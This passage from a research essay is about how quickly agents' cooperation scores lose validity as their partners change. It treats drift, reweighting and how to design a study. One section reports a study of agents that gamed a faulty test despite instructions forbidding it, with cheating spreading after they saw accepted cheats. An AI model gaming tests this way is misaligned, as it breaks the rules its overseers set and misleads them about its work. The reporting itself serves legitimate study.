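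Free-riders earn more than contributors in both teams. Contributors earn 2.5 of the 7.5 points in total, so if agents multiply in proportion to their own payoffs, the contributors' share of the population falls from 50% to 33%. But the first team earns 4 points and the second earns 3.5. If the second team's owner copies the first team, the contributors' share of the population rises to 67%, the same as in the first team.

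Huynh and colleagues report that Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, found that evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. It therefore helps to know how companies decide which agents to keep before forecasting the mix of partners an agent will meet. A firm that ranks its purchasing agents by the savings each has made would be selecting individuals, even if it would earn more by comparing departments.

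### Cheating that spreads by example

So far, only the agents' shares of the population have changed, as the formula for a score assumes. An agent can also change its behaviour after seeing what others get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The task was programming, so the evidence bears on cooperation only by analogy.

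Each agent got a problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

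In those teams the cheats came from live teammates, so agents who saw one may have been working on problems that invited cheating anyway. Vaid removed this doubt by planting the cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate of cheating comes largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

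The overall cheating rate is an average weighted by the mix of records, just as it would be for a mix of partners. If 10% of GPT-4.1's jobs came with one accepted cheat in the record and the rest with none, it would cheat in 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 86%, or about 17%, of its jobs. At 50%, it would cheat in about 48%. A test that used only clean records would give 9% in either case. Each accepted cheat can enter other agents' records, so the share of jobs with a cheat in the record may keep growing.

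Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. When agents saw an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. This may be partly because agents can still learn a working method from the record, however it is labelled. A warning from an honest agent worked better, but mainly if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. When it came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated.

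Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater and no labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

How long the influence lasts depends on what an agent carries over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A purchasing agent that starts each negotiation with an empty context might therefore soon return to its old behaviour, while one that reads a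 shared log of past deals might not.

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This kind of influence would not affect such an agent's score, at least in this task.

Broken promises may spread between negotiating agents as cheats do between programmers, though this is still conjecture. An agent that sees a rival profit from a bluff has a similar example to copy, and it could take a closed deal as a sign that the bluff was accepted. But bargaining instructions seldom forbid a tactic as plainly as Vaid's instructions forbade cheating, and the negotiating partner can object.

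### When publishing a score changes behaviour

A score can also affect the population because people act on it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their theory is about statistical models in general. Applying it to cooperation scores is conjecture, but scores could plausibly influence the population in three ways.

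Published scores could change which agents people deploy. The simulated users above learned about payoffs from one other user at a time, whereas everyone could see a public ranking at once. The effect would depend on what the ranking measures. Buyers who want a trustworthy agent might choose one with a high cooperation score. Buyers who care only about earnings might avoid such an agent, because GPT-4o cooperated most in the single-round games of *CoopEval* and earned least.

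Platforms could use scores to decide which agents meet, for instance by matching high scorers with one another. Owners of aggressive agents could use a public list of cooperative agents to find easy targets.

The last two routes can have opposite effects on the same agent. Take the responsive agent from the invented example, which cooperates 91% of the time when 10% of its partners defect and 55% of the time when half of them do. Suppose first that a platform places agents with published scores above 0.8 in a pool where 10% of partners defect, and all others in a pool where half defect. Whether the agent's published score is 0.91 or 0.55, the platform gives it partners with whom it cooperates at that rate. Either score is therefore correct once published, and every later test will appear to confirm whichever one the first test produced.

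Suppose instead that exploiters seek out agents with a score above 0.8. An agent with a published score of 0.91 attracts them and then cooperates only 55% of the time. The tester corrects the score to 0.55, the exploiters lose interest, and the agent's cooperation rate returns to 91%. Each retest is accurate when the tester runs it, but publishing the new score changes which agents the tested agent meets, so the score is wrong again.

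### When repeated revalidation settles

A score is stable if publishing it leads to the behaviour it predicts. If T(s) is the agent's cooperation rate after a tester publishes the score s, then s is stable when T(s) = s. In the general theory, a model is stable if it still best fits the data that its own use produces. The matching rule above has two stable scores, 0.91 and 0.55, and the exploiters' rule has none.

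With a gradual response, repeated revalidation can find a stable point. Suppose the share of defectors among the responsive agent's partners is 0.1 before publication and 0.1 + 0.5s afterwards, because exploiters look for higher scores in proportion. Then

T(s) = 1 − 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.5s) = 0.91 − 0.45s,

which equals s at about 0.63. A tester who publishes 0.91 and replaces it with the observed rate each time gets 0.50, 0.68, 0.60, 0.64 and so on. Each error is 0.45 times the previous one, with the opposite sign.

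In this linear case, the scores converge from any starting point if a change of one percentage point in the published score changes the later rate by less than one point. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for repeated retraining, which limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The limit depends on the shape of the function that measures the model's errors. For a single published rate judged by squared error, their condition reduces to the one above.

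Using older results as well as the latest can help scores settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, trained on data from earlier rounds along with the latest and reached a stable point faster and in a wider class of problems. In the example, publishing the average of the last score and the new rate gives scores of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.63, without the large swings. Averaging would not settle the case where exploiters react to a threshold of 0.8, because that case has no stable score.

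A stable point can still be a bad outcome. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts a stable point with an optimal one, where the error is as small as possible after accounting for each model's effect on its own data. With the matching rule, scores of 0.91 and 0.55 are both exactly right on average, but single decisions are harder to predict at 0.55 (mean squared error 0.25) than at 0.91 (0.08). *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a more extreme case, in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of all. The lower score is also worse for the agent's partners, because they get less cooperation.

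Revalidation reaches a stable point only if each new test uses the partners the agent meets after publication. A tester who reruns the original test with the original partners will get 0.91 every time, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the score still holds. The tester must also wait for owners and platforms to react to the last score. If new models arrive in the meantime, T changes, and the next result reflects both the new models and the reaction to the last score.

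## Which changes can be corrected for and which require new tests

Retesting an agent with its current partners takes time, but a tester can sometimes recalculate the old score instead, depending on what has changed. Machine learning researchers classify such changes because a model validated on one set of data often has to work on another.

Let X stand for what a forecaster knows about an interaction in advance, such as the agent's score, the type of partner and the setting. Let Y stand for whether the agent then cooperates. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and dataset shift is any difference between that distribution at validation and now. There are two ways to split it:

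P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome.

### Covariate shift, prior shift and concept drift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, aggressive suppliers become more common, but the purchasing agent treats each kind of supplier as it did before.

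In prior shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This fits cases where a test result is a symptom of how an agent behaves. Suppose 70% of the agents on a platform are cooperative, and a test passes 80% of the cooperative agents and 30% of the others. Then 65% of all agents pass, and 86% of those are cooperative. If the share of cooperative agents falls to 40%, only 64% of the agents that pass are cooperative, even though the test still passes the same percentage of each group. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, P(Y | X) can change under prior shift even though P(X | Y) does not.

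Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, an agent might start to cooperate less with the same suppliers because the platform now displays old disputes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) instead applies the term to any change in P(X, Y) and uses "class drift" for a change in P(Y | X), which would include the pass-rate example.

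*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that covariate shift and prior shift are comparatively easy to handle mathematically because one conditional distribution stays fixed. For prior shift, *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction using Bayes' theorem that needs only the new share of cooperative agents, p, which can be calculated from the pass rate. If the pass rate has dropped from 65% to 50%, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.4. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

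However, the correction works only if the tester has identified the type of shift correctly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. In the example, a tester who attributed the lower pass rate to covariate shift would assume that 86% of the agents that pass and 40% of those that fail are still cooperative. With half of the agents passing, the tester would estimate that 63% of all the agents are cooperative instead of 40%. The pass rate is the same under both interpretations, so the tester would have to observe how some of the agents behave to tell which is correct.

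### How far and how fast

Webb and colleagues propose four measures of drift. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, and duration is the length of that period. Path length is the total distance the distribution moves during the period. Rate is how fast the distribution is changing at a given moment, and the average rate is path length divided by duration. The invented cases below have two types of partner, one of them aggressive, and use total variation distance, so the distance between two distributions is the size of the change in the share of aggressive partners.

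| Share of aggressive partners | Magnitude | Duration | Path length | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 20% to 50% | 0.3 | 6 months | 0.3 | 0.05 a month |
| Rises to 50% and falls back to 20% | 0 | 6 months | 0.6 | 0.10 a month |
| Jumps from 20% to 50% overnight | 0.3 | 1 day | 0.3 | 0.30 a day |

A tester who compared only the first and last day of the second case would conclude that nothing had happened.

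The pattern of drift affects how testers plan. DeepSeek suddenly switched the model behind an existing name, while a popular new model takes weeks to reach its full share of use. Drift can also recur, as with the invented exploiters who come and go with an agent's published score. Testers have reason to keep old results, which may become useful again if the same mix of partners returns. Webb and colleagues also describe very short episodes, which they call blips. The one-day surge of trading messages on Moltbook resembles one, and an owner who rewrote an agent's score that day would have had to change it back.

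A single measure of how far a distribution has shifted can hide which variables changed. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of electricity trading in south-eastern Australia. Drift rose sharply on 2 May 1997, when a trial market between states began, but most of the rise came from three of the five input variables. Adding variables also never lowers the total variation distance, and with many variables it tends towards its maximum of 1 because small differences accumulate. A tester who records twenty features of every interaction would therefore do better to track partner types, platform settings and cooperation rates separately.

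### When only the mix changes

If the agent still treats each type of partner as before, the tester can forecast its new score from the old results. The tester weights each episode with partner type j by q′(j)/q(j), that type's new share divided by its share in the test, and takes the weighted average.

Suppose a test had 50 episodes with mild partners and 50 with tough ones. The agent cooperated in 45 of the mild episodes and 20 of the tough ones, for a score of 0.65. Tough partners now make up 90% of the mix. Each tough episode gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each mild one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the new forecast is

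(20 × 1.8 + 45 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.45.

The forecast is less certain than 100 episodes would suggest, because it rests mostly on half of them. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(50 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)² / (50 × 1.8² + 50 × 0.2²) = 10,000 / 164 ≈ 61.

The reweighted result is about as precise as a result from 61 episodes with the new mix. Precision falls much further if the test included few partners of the type that becomes more common. If only 2 of 100 episodes had tough partners and the new mix is half tough partners, the effective sample size is about 8. Splitting the episodes evenly among k partner types limits this loss, because the effective sample size can then never fall below 1/k of the episodes. A test that exactly matches the current mix of partners may therefore be a poor basis for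 predicting scores under a future mix.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded types capture every difference that matters. Experiments with people suggest that this assumption can fail. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 studies from 65 sites, where laboratories repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. They predicted one site's result from another's after adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than unadjusted intervals, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

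However, Jin and colleagues also found that the unobserved part of the shift was usually smaller than the observed part when both were measured on a standard scale. Intervals that assumed this were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones. A tester might likewise widen the interval around a reweighted forecast in proportion to how far the mix of partners has moved. But Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings where many small, accidental differences add up. Agents' partners may change for less accidental reasons, such as exploiters seeking out cooperative agents or owners copying whatever earns most. The unobserved shift could then be much larger than the observed one.

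### When a new type of partner appears

A new type has a share of zero in the old test, so its weight would require dividing by zero. Old results can then give only a range, as with the purchasing agent's new negotiators. Let u be the share of interactions with unseen partners and S the agent's score with the familiar ones, reweighted if necessary. The present score lies between

(1 − u) × S and (1 − u) × S + u.

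With S = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the range is 0.56 to 0.86. Its width is always u, no matter how many episodes the old test had.

For a yes-or-no decision, the lower end of the range may be enough. Consider a company that lets agents with a score of at least 0.8 buy without approval. It can keep trusting an agent that scored 0.9 until unseen partners exceed 11% of its interactions, because even if the agent scored 0 with all of them, its overall score would be 0.89 × 0.9, just above 0.8. For an agent that scored exactly 0.8, any share of unseen partners puts the lower end below the threshold.

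Assuming that the agent's cooperation rate with the newcomers will fall between its lowest and highest rates with old partners would narrow the range, but that assumption may be wrong. If those rates were 0.4 and 0.9, the score in the example would lie between 0.68 and 0.83. In the shared-risk experiments, however, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even less with the most generous partners than with partners who gave nothing, which a tester who had tried only stingy and fair partners would not have expected.

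A small test narrows the range of possible overall scores much more than such an assumption does. After 25 episodes with the new type, the 95% margin of error for the agent's cooperation rate with it is at most about 0.20 either way. Because that type accounts for 30% of interactions, it contributes a margin of only 0.06 to the overall score. The range shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 12, ignoring uncertainty in the old results. So it makes sense to spend a limited testing budget first on new types that account for a large share of interactions.

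### When the agent treats the same partners differently

Reweighting fails without any warning when P(Y | X) itself has changed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, show how large the error can be. They had copies of a model play social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many earlier rounds the players could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated as follows:

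| Earlier rounds visible | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% |
| 3 | 84.9% |
| 5 | 36.2% |
| 10 | 23.4% |
| 80 | 20.6% |

Suppose a tester scored this model with two visible rounds, and the platform then extended the record to eighty rounds. The game and the type of partner stay the same, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the forecast at 92.1%. The forecast would also look precise, because the three runs with two visible rounds had a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points.

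The partners' memory also grew in that experiment, so part of the fall may be a response to partners who had become less cooperative. In another design, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw eighty rounds with one that saw two. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, so an agent's own memory also affects how much it cooperates. As the visible history grew, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game but stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

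Some changes of this kind become correctable if the tester records more about each interaction. Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content mattered, not only its length. If X includes the record's content, a change in records is a covariate shift. The earlier calculation of GPT-4.1's cheating rate under different mixes of records worked this way.

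A tester can correct for a change only if they tried the relevant settings in advance. Results with two and three visible rounds would not have revealed the steep drop at five. Changes in norms are even harder to correct for, because nobody can list beforehand every convention that counterparts might adopt.

Once the relation has changed in an unrecorded way, only new observations help, though they need not replace the whole profile. In their earlier paper, Webb and colleagues use "subconcept drift" for a change that affects only some inputs, such as a new form of fraud that leaves the signs of older forms intact. Similarly, an agent may have changed its behaviour only towards tough partners, but the tester has to sample every important partner type to find out which entries are out of date.

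With new observations, a tester can also calculate how much of a decline is due to the mix. Jin and colleagues divide the difference between two sites into an observed and an unobserved part, and the same arithmetic works here. The agent that scored 0.65 in the test had a reweighted forecast of 0.45. If its observed rate is now 0.36, then 20 of the 29 percentage points it lost come from the mix and 9 from other changes, such as harsher treatment of the same partner types. A tester who looked only at the total might attribute the whole decline to the new mix.

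### Publishing a profile or a worst case

Publishing the partner profile instead of the average can make a score last longer. In the reweighting example, the profile is 0.9 with mild partners and 0.4 with tough ones. A company that expects 10% tough partners can calculate a score of 0.85, and one that expects 90% can calculate 0.45. The profile also shows which types of partner are missing. But it doesn't show when an existing entry is out of date, and exploiters can use it to learn which type of partner to imitate.

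Testers can also report the lowest score over all plausible mixes. If a tester thinks the share of tough partners could rise from 50% to at most 70%, the worst case is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. The result depends heavily on what counts as plausible. If any mix is possible, the worst case is the lowest entry in the profile, 0.4. Jin and colleagues found a similar problem with worst-case intervals. When they used data to set the size of the shift, the intervals were reliable but too wide.

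Worst-case scores are useful to a company that must decide whether an agent may spend money without approval, but they are a poor way to rank agents. Of the two invented agents, the steady one has a worst case of 0.7 and the responsive one only 0.1. Ranking by the worst case would therefore favour the steady agent, even though it is easier to exploit.

### Measuring components instead of whole games

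A more ambitious option is to measure the properties that lead an agent to cooperate or defect, instead of how often it does so. These include capabilities (what the agent can do), such as predicting how a partner will respond, and propensities (what it tends to do), such as keeping a promise even when that leaves it worse off. Testing one property across many tasks makes it easier to tell unwillingness to cooperate from a failure to understand the game. If the properties stay the same when partners change, testers could combine their measurements to forecast how the agent will behave in new conditions.

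Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to model propensities. More capability normally helps, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. In a negotiation, for example, an agent that never concedes loses the deal and one that always concedes gives away the gains. Their model therefore assigns each task a range of suitable levels:

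P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − low)) × σ(a × (high − θ)).

Here θ is the agent's propensity, low and high are the ends of the range, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steeply success falls off outside the range, and A scales the peak to 1.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found modest support for the proposal. They trained classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, first using only the capabilities each question demands, then adding the question's propensity ranges. On benchmarks the classifiers had not seen, adding propensities improved accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. They studied traits such as risk aversion and introversion, and left social settings for future work.

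The study also found that propensities are easy to change by prompting. Across seven prompts that asked for different levels of a trait, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and trait. Keeping an agent's prompt fixed would prevent that change, but the agent still reads messages from its counterparts and instructions from the platform. The study did not test whether those have a similar effect.

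*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a component can depend on the setting. In one of its games, each player receives a secret number, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other player's claim. A bluffing rate fitted to each model predicted held-out choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic solutions tested. But when the researchers described the game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 0.08 to about 0.66, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. Rates measured under the first description would therefore have predicted Claude Haiku's bluffing under the second but greatly underestimated GPT-4o-mini's.

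Component tests can also give wrong results because of ordinary technical faults. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the first version of their study because a limit on answer length had made some models return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. These errors invalidated the profile they had published for Kimi K2.

Tests aimed at cooperation itself are at an early stage. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released questions for 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, competitiveness and altruism. One language model wrote each question for a given range on a seven-level scale, and another judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks the questions, but Romero and colleagues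 have not yet used them to estimate any AI system's propensities, so nobody knows whether a cooperativeness score from this battery would stay valid longer than one from a game.

Some components should be more stable than a cooperation score because they can be measured without a partner. An agent's ability to calculate the payoffs of a game, for instance, doesn't depend on who else is in the market. Its tendency to keep promises may well depend on that, in which case the measurement needs its own partner profile. Even if the components were perfectly stable, the forecast could fail, because the rule for combining them assumes a relation between components and outcome that can also drift. For example, skill at spotting unreliable partners helps an agent less once those partners learn to hide the signs.

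### Why whole games are still needed

Whole games test the combination directly. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared 41 models in six games and reports that their profiles predict how well teams of models do scientific work. Models often came within 20% of the best joint outcome in a coordination game (64%) but hardly ever in a game about sharing a common resource (less than 1%). A single measure of cooperativeness would miss this difference.

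The Concordia contest combined the two approaches. Smith and colleagues inferred each agent's abilities from its scores in scenarios they had labelled with the skills required. The best agents differed from the baseline agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Models that used the labels, the type of scenario and the agent's role predicted scores significantly better than a constant guess. A constant guess is easy to beat, but the result suggests that researchers can use whole games to identify which components matter.

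Games can also reveal failures that no one would expect from any single agent's properties. In the shared-risk game, one Qwen agent often made a group of five Gemini agents miss the target, although each of the six would look like a reasonable contributor if tested alone.

A tester could therefore predict an agent's behavior from its components and use a game to check the prediction. For the purchasing agent, the tester would predict how it will treat a supplier's new negotiator, then let the two bargain. If the prediction fails, either one of the measurements is wrong or the list of components is incomplete.

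## Measuring how fast validity falls

Having one agent bargain with a supplier's new negotiator shows whether the forecast for that agent holds. To learn how long cooperation scores usually stay valid, researchers would have to compare many agents' scores with how those agents later behave, and repeat the comparison as the agents' partners change. No published study appears to have done this with deployed agents.

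The closest work compares successive models. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Zúñiga Bolívar also compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their predecessors. So when a supplier upgrades its negotiating agent, the agents that deal with it may face a very different partner. But these comparisons don't test whether an older agent's score still predicts how it will treat newer agents. Affonso designed his 38 games to be reused as new models come out, which would help with repeated testing, but a study of validity would also need to measure an outcome outside the games.

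### Keeping the agents fixed while the partners change

To measure decay, researchers could score a panel of agents, then freeze both the agents and the test. Each quarter after that, they would have the frozen agents negotiate with a cohort of partners released that quarter and record each agent's cooperation rate. The correlation between the original scores and the new rates is the validity correlation for that cohort, which measures how accurately the scores rank the agents. Calibration needs a separate measure, such as the average gap between predicted and observed rates.

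The frozen agents should also meet their original partners again each quarter. If they treat those partners differently from before, something other than the partners has changed, such as the software that runs the models.

Each cohort needs many partners. With small cohorts, a researcher could mistake chance differences between cohorts for a fall in validity, as in the earlier example with four and 40 partners.

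Partners are not the only thing that changes between quarters, so the design should cross them with the other possible causes. Suppose a study finds these validity correlations for the same frozen agents:

| | Old platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Old partners** | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| **New partners** | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The new partners alone lower the correlation by 0.12 and the new platform alone by 0.03. Together they lower it by 0.25, so 0.10 of the fall appears only when both change, perhaps because the new partners exploit a messaging feature that the old ones ignored. Someone with only the top left and bottom right cells would know that validity had halved but could not tell how much each change contributed.

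Adding updated agents as a third factor shows whether an old score carries over to an agent's successor. If a language model reads the transcripts and decides whether an agent cooperated, that judge is a fourth factor, because a stricter new judge would lower every cooperation rate even if no agent behaved differently. Testing this factor requires no extra games, since the old and new judges can grade the same saved transcripts. Two versions each of the agents, partners and platform require eight sets of games, and grading each set with both judges covers all sixteen combinations.

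### A backtest with old models

The cohort design takes years to produce results. A backtest could produce initial results much sooner, because anyone who kept the weights of old open models can still run them.

Suppose the researchers choose 1 January 2025 as the cutoff. They build agents on models that were available by then and score them with partners that were also available. They then pair the same agents with partners from each later quarter. DeepSeek R1, released later that month, would belong to the first cohort. The researchers must not use results from these later cohorts to choose the games or adjust the scores, since a tester on the cutoff date would not have had those results.

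Old agents are harder to recover for a backtest than old models, because few suppliers will have kept the prompts and tools they used in early 2025. Some closed models are no longer available either. Newer models may also have been trained on text about the test games. The backtest would compare the scores only with behaviour in staged negotiations, so even a successful one would not show how well they predict behaviour in deployment.

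Splitting one period's data at random is easier but can't reveal decay. If researchers compute the score from half of a quarter's partners and measure the outcome with the other half, both halves come from the same population. The correlation between score and outcome then shows how well the score carries over to similar partners, and it can stay high even if the population is about to change quickly. Pooling two years of data before the split doesn't help, because both halves then include partners from the second year and the score already contains information about the future.

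*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) shows how much error a check within one period can miss. Its model for predicting arrests of young people in Chicago was almost perfectly calibrated for the generation it was built on, but overpredicted arrests by 89% for people born 6 to 17 years later.

A random split is still useful as a baseline. For example, agents' cooperation scores might correlate at 0.60 between two random halves of the first quarter's partners, but at 0.40 between the first quarter's partners and the fourth's. If each comparison uses the same number of partners, the difference of 0.20 is attributable to change over time.

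### What to decide before seeing the results

Researchers who can choose among many cohorts and outcomes can find decay, or its absence, almost at will. They should therefore preregister the study by publishing their main choices before collecting results. These include the dates that separate the cohorts, the rule for selecting partners, how failed replies are treated, and whether each partner counts equally or in proportion to its use.

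The result can depend on which outcome is measured. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. If a frozen agent cooperated with it through round ten, the agent's payoff would reflect the loss, but its choices would not, because the game ends before it can respond.

Finally, the researchers should state the smallest fall that would matter to someone who uses the score. One way to judge this is to ask how often the higher-scored of two randomly chosen agents turns out to be the more cooperative one. If scores and later rates jointly follow a normal distribution, the probability is

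1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the validity correlation. This gives 67% at a correlation of 0.50, 63% at 0.40 and 60% at 0.30, compared with 50% for a useless score. A company that uses scores to choose between agents might decide that it can live with the first drop but not the second. A company that uses a threshold should set a limit on calibration error instead, for example that observed cooperation must stay within 5 percentage points of the prediction.

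### Why a half-life can mislead

A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall to half its value. It is a convenient summary if validity falls exponentially, which means losing the same fraction in every equal period:

r(t) = r(0) × e^(−kt), with a half-life of ln 2 / k.

If the validity correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in six months, the decay rate is k = ln(0.50/0.40) / 6 = 0.037 per month, and the half-life is about 19 months.

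But two measurements can't show that the fall is exponential. The invented histories below all start at 0.50 and reach 0.40 after six months.

| History | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fall | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Same loss every month | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Exponential fall towards 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| One popular release in month 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

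The third history is plausible because part of a score reflects how an agent treats everyone. GPT-5 Nano defects against nearly any partner, so its score should stay low even if all its partners are replaced. In the social relations model, new partners can remove the part of the ranking that comes from interactions with the old ones, but the agent effects remain. The correlation in this row never falls to half its initial value.

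A half-life is nearly meaningless for the last history. Suppose the whole fall from 0.50 to 0.40 happened in the week after the release. A curve fitted to all six months gives a half-life of 19 months, while a curve fitted to that week gives three weeks. Neither figure predicts the next fall, which depends on when another widely used model comes out. Changes in model use come in bursts, so before trusting any single rate, I would want to see the correlation for every cohort next to the dates of major releases and platform changes.

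### How many agents a study needs

The standard way to compare two correlations is to convert each with Fisher's transformation,

z(r) = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

because the sampling error of z depends almost entirely on the number of agents, n. Its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two independent samples, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each sample needs

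n = 3 + 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂)]².

Detecting a fall in validity from 0.50 to 0.30, which takes z from 0.549 to 0.310, requires about 276 agents in each sample. Detecting a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would take about 1,000 in each. With only 276 in each, an observed fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would be statistically compatible both with no fall at all and with a half-life as short as about six months.

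Current panels are far smaller. Affonso tested 25 models, and *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* compared 41. Two independent samples of 25 models would have about a 12% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.50 to 0.30, and two samples of 41 would have about an 18% chance. A study of this size that found no decay would be only weak evidence that validity had not fallen.

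Freezing the agents reduces the number needed, because the same agents then face both the old and the new partners and much of the sampling error cancels. The usual formula for correlations that share a variable gives about 100 agents if their cooperation rates with the old and new partners correlate at 0.7, and about 160 if they correlate at 0.5. Both numbers are still several times the size of the largest panel.

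A correlation across a small number of agents stays imprecise however many games each agent plays. Suppose agents' true cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 yes-or-no decisions per agent, random error would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.47, and with 500 decisions it would hardly reduce it at all. But even with unlimited decisions per agent, a measured correlation of 0.50 across 25 agents would have a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.75. Affonso's 51,906 games therefore provide a lot of evidence about each of the 25 models but very little about a correlation across them.

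An additional agent adds less to the panel if it behaves like one already included. The four leading Anthropic models in Affonso's study all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so including all four adds little to including one. Researchers could enlarge the panel by writing different prompts and code around the same model, as the 25 teams in the Concordia contest did. The results would then apply to differences in how people build agents, but might not apply to differences between models.

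### Risk models in hospitals

Medical researchers have measured decay for longer and with far larger samples. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict whether a patient would suffer a kidney injury in hospital. They built the models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years.

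All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, at around 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but they increasingly overpredicted risk. One reason, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), is that injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, it would have ended up about 24% too high. The overprediction grew for the regression models but stayed small for a random forest and a neural network, so the type of model can affect how long its predictions stay accurate. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports the same contrast between stable ranking and worsening calibration for models that predict death within 30 days.

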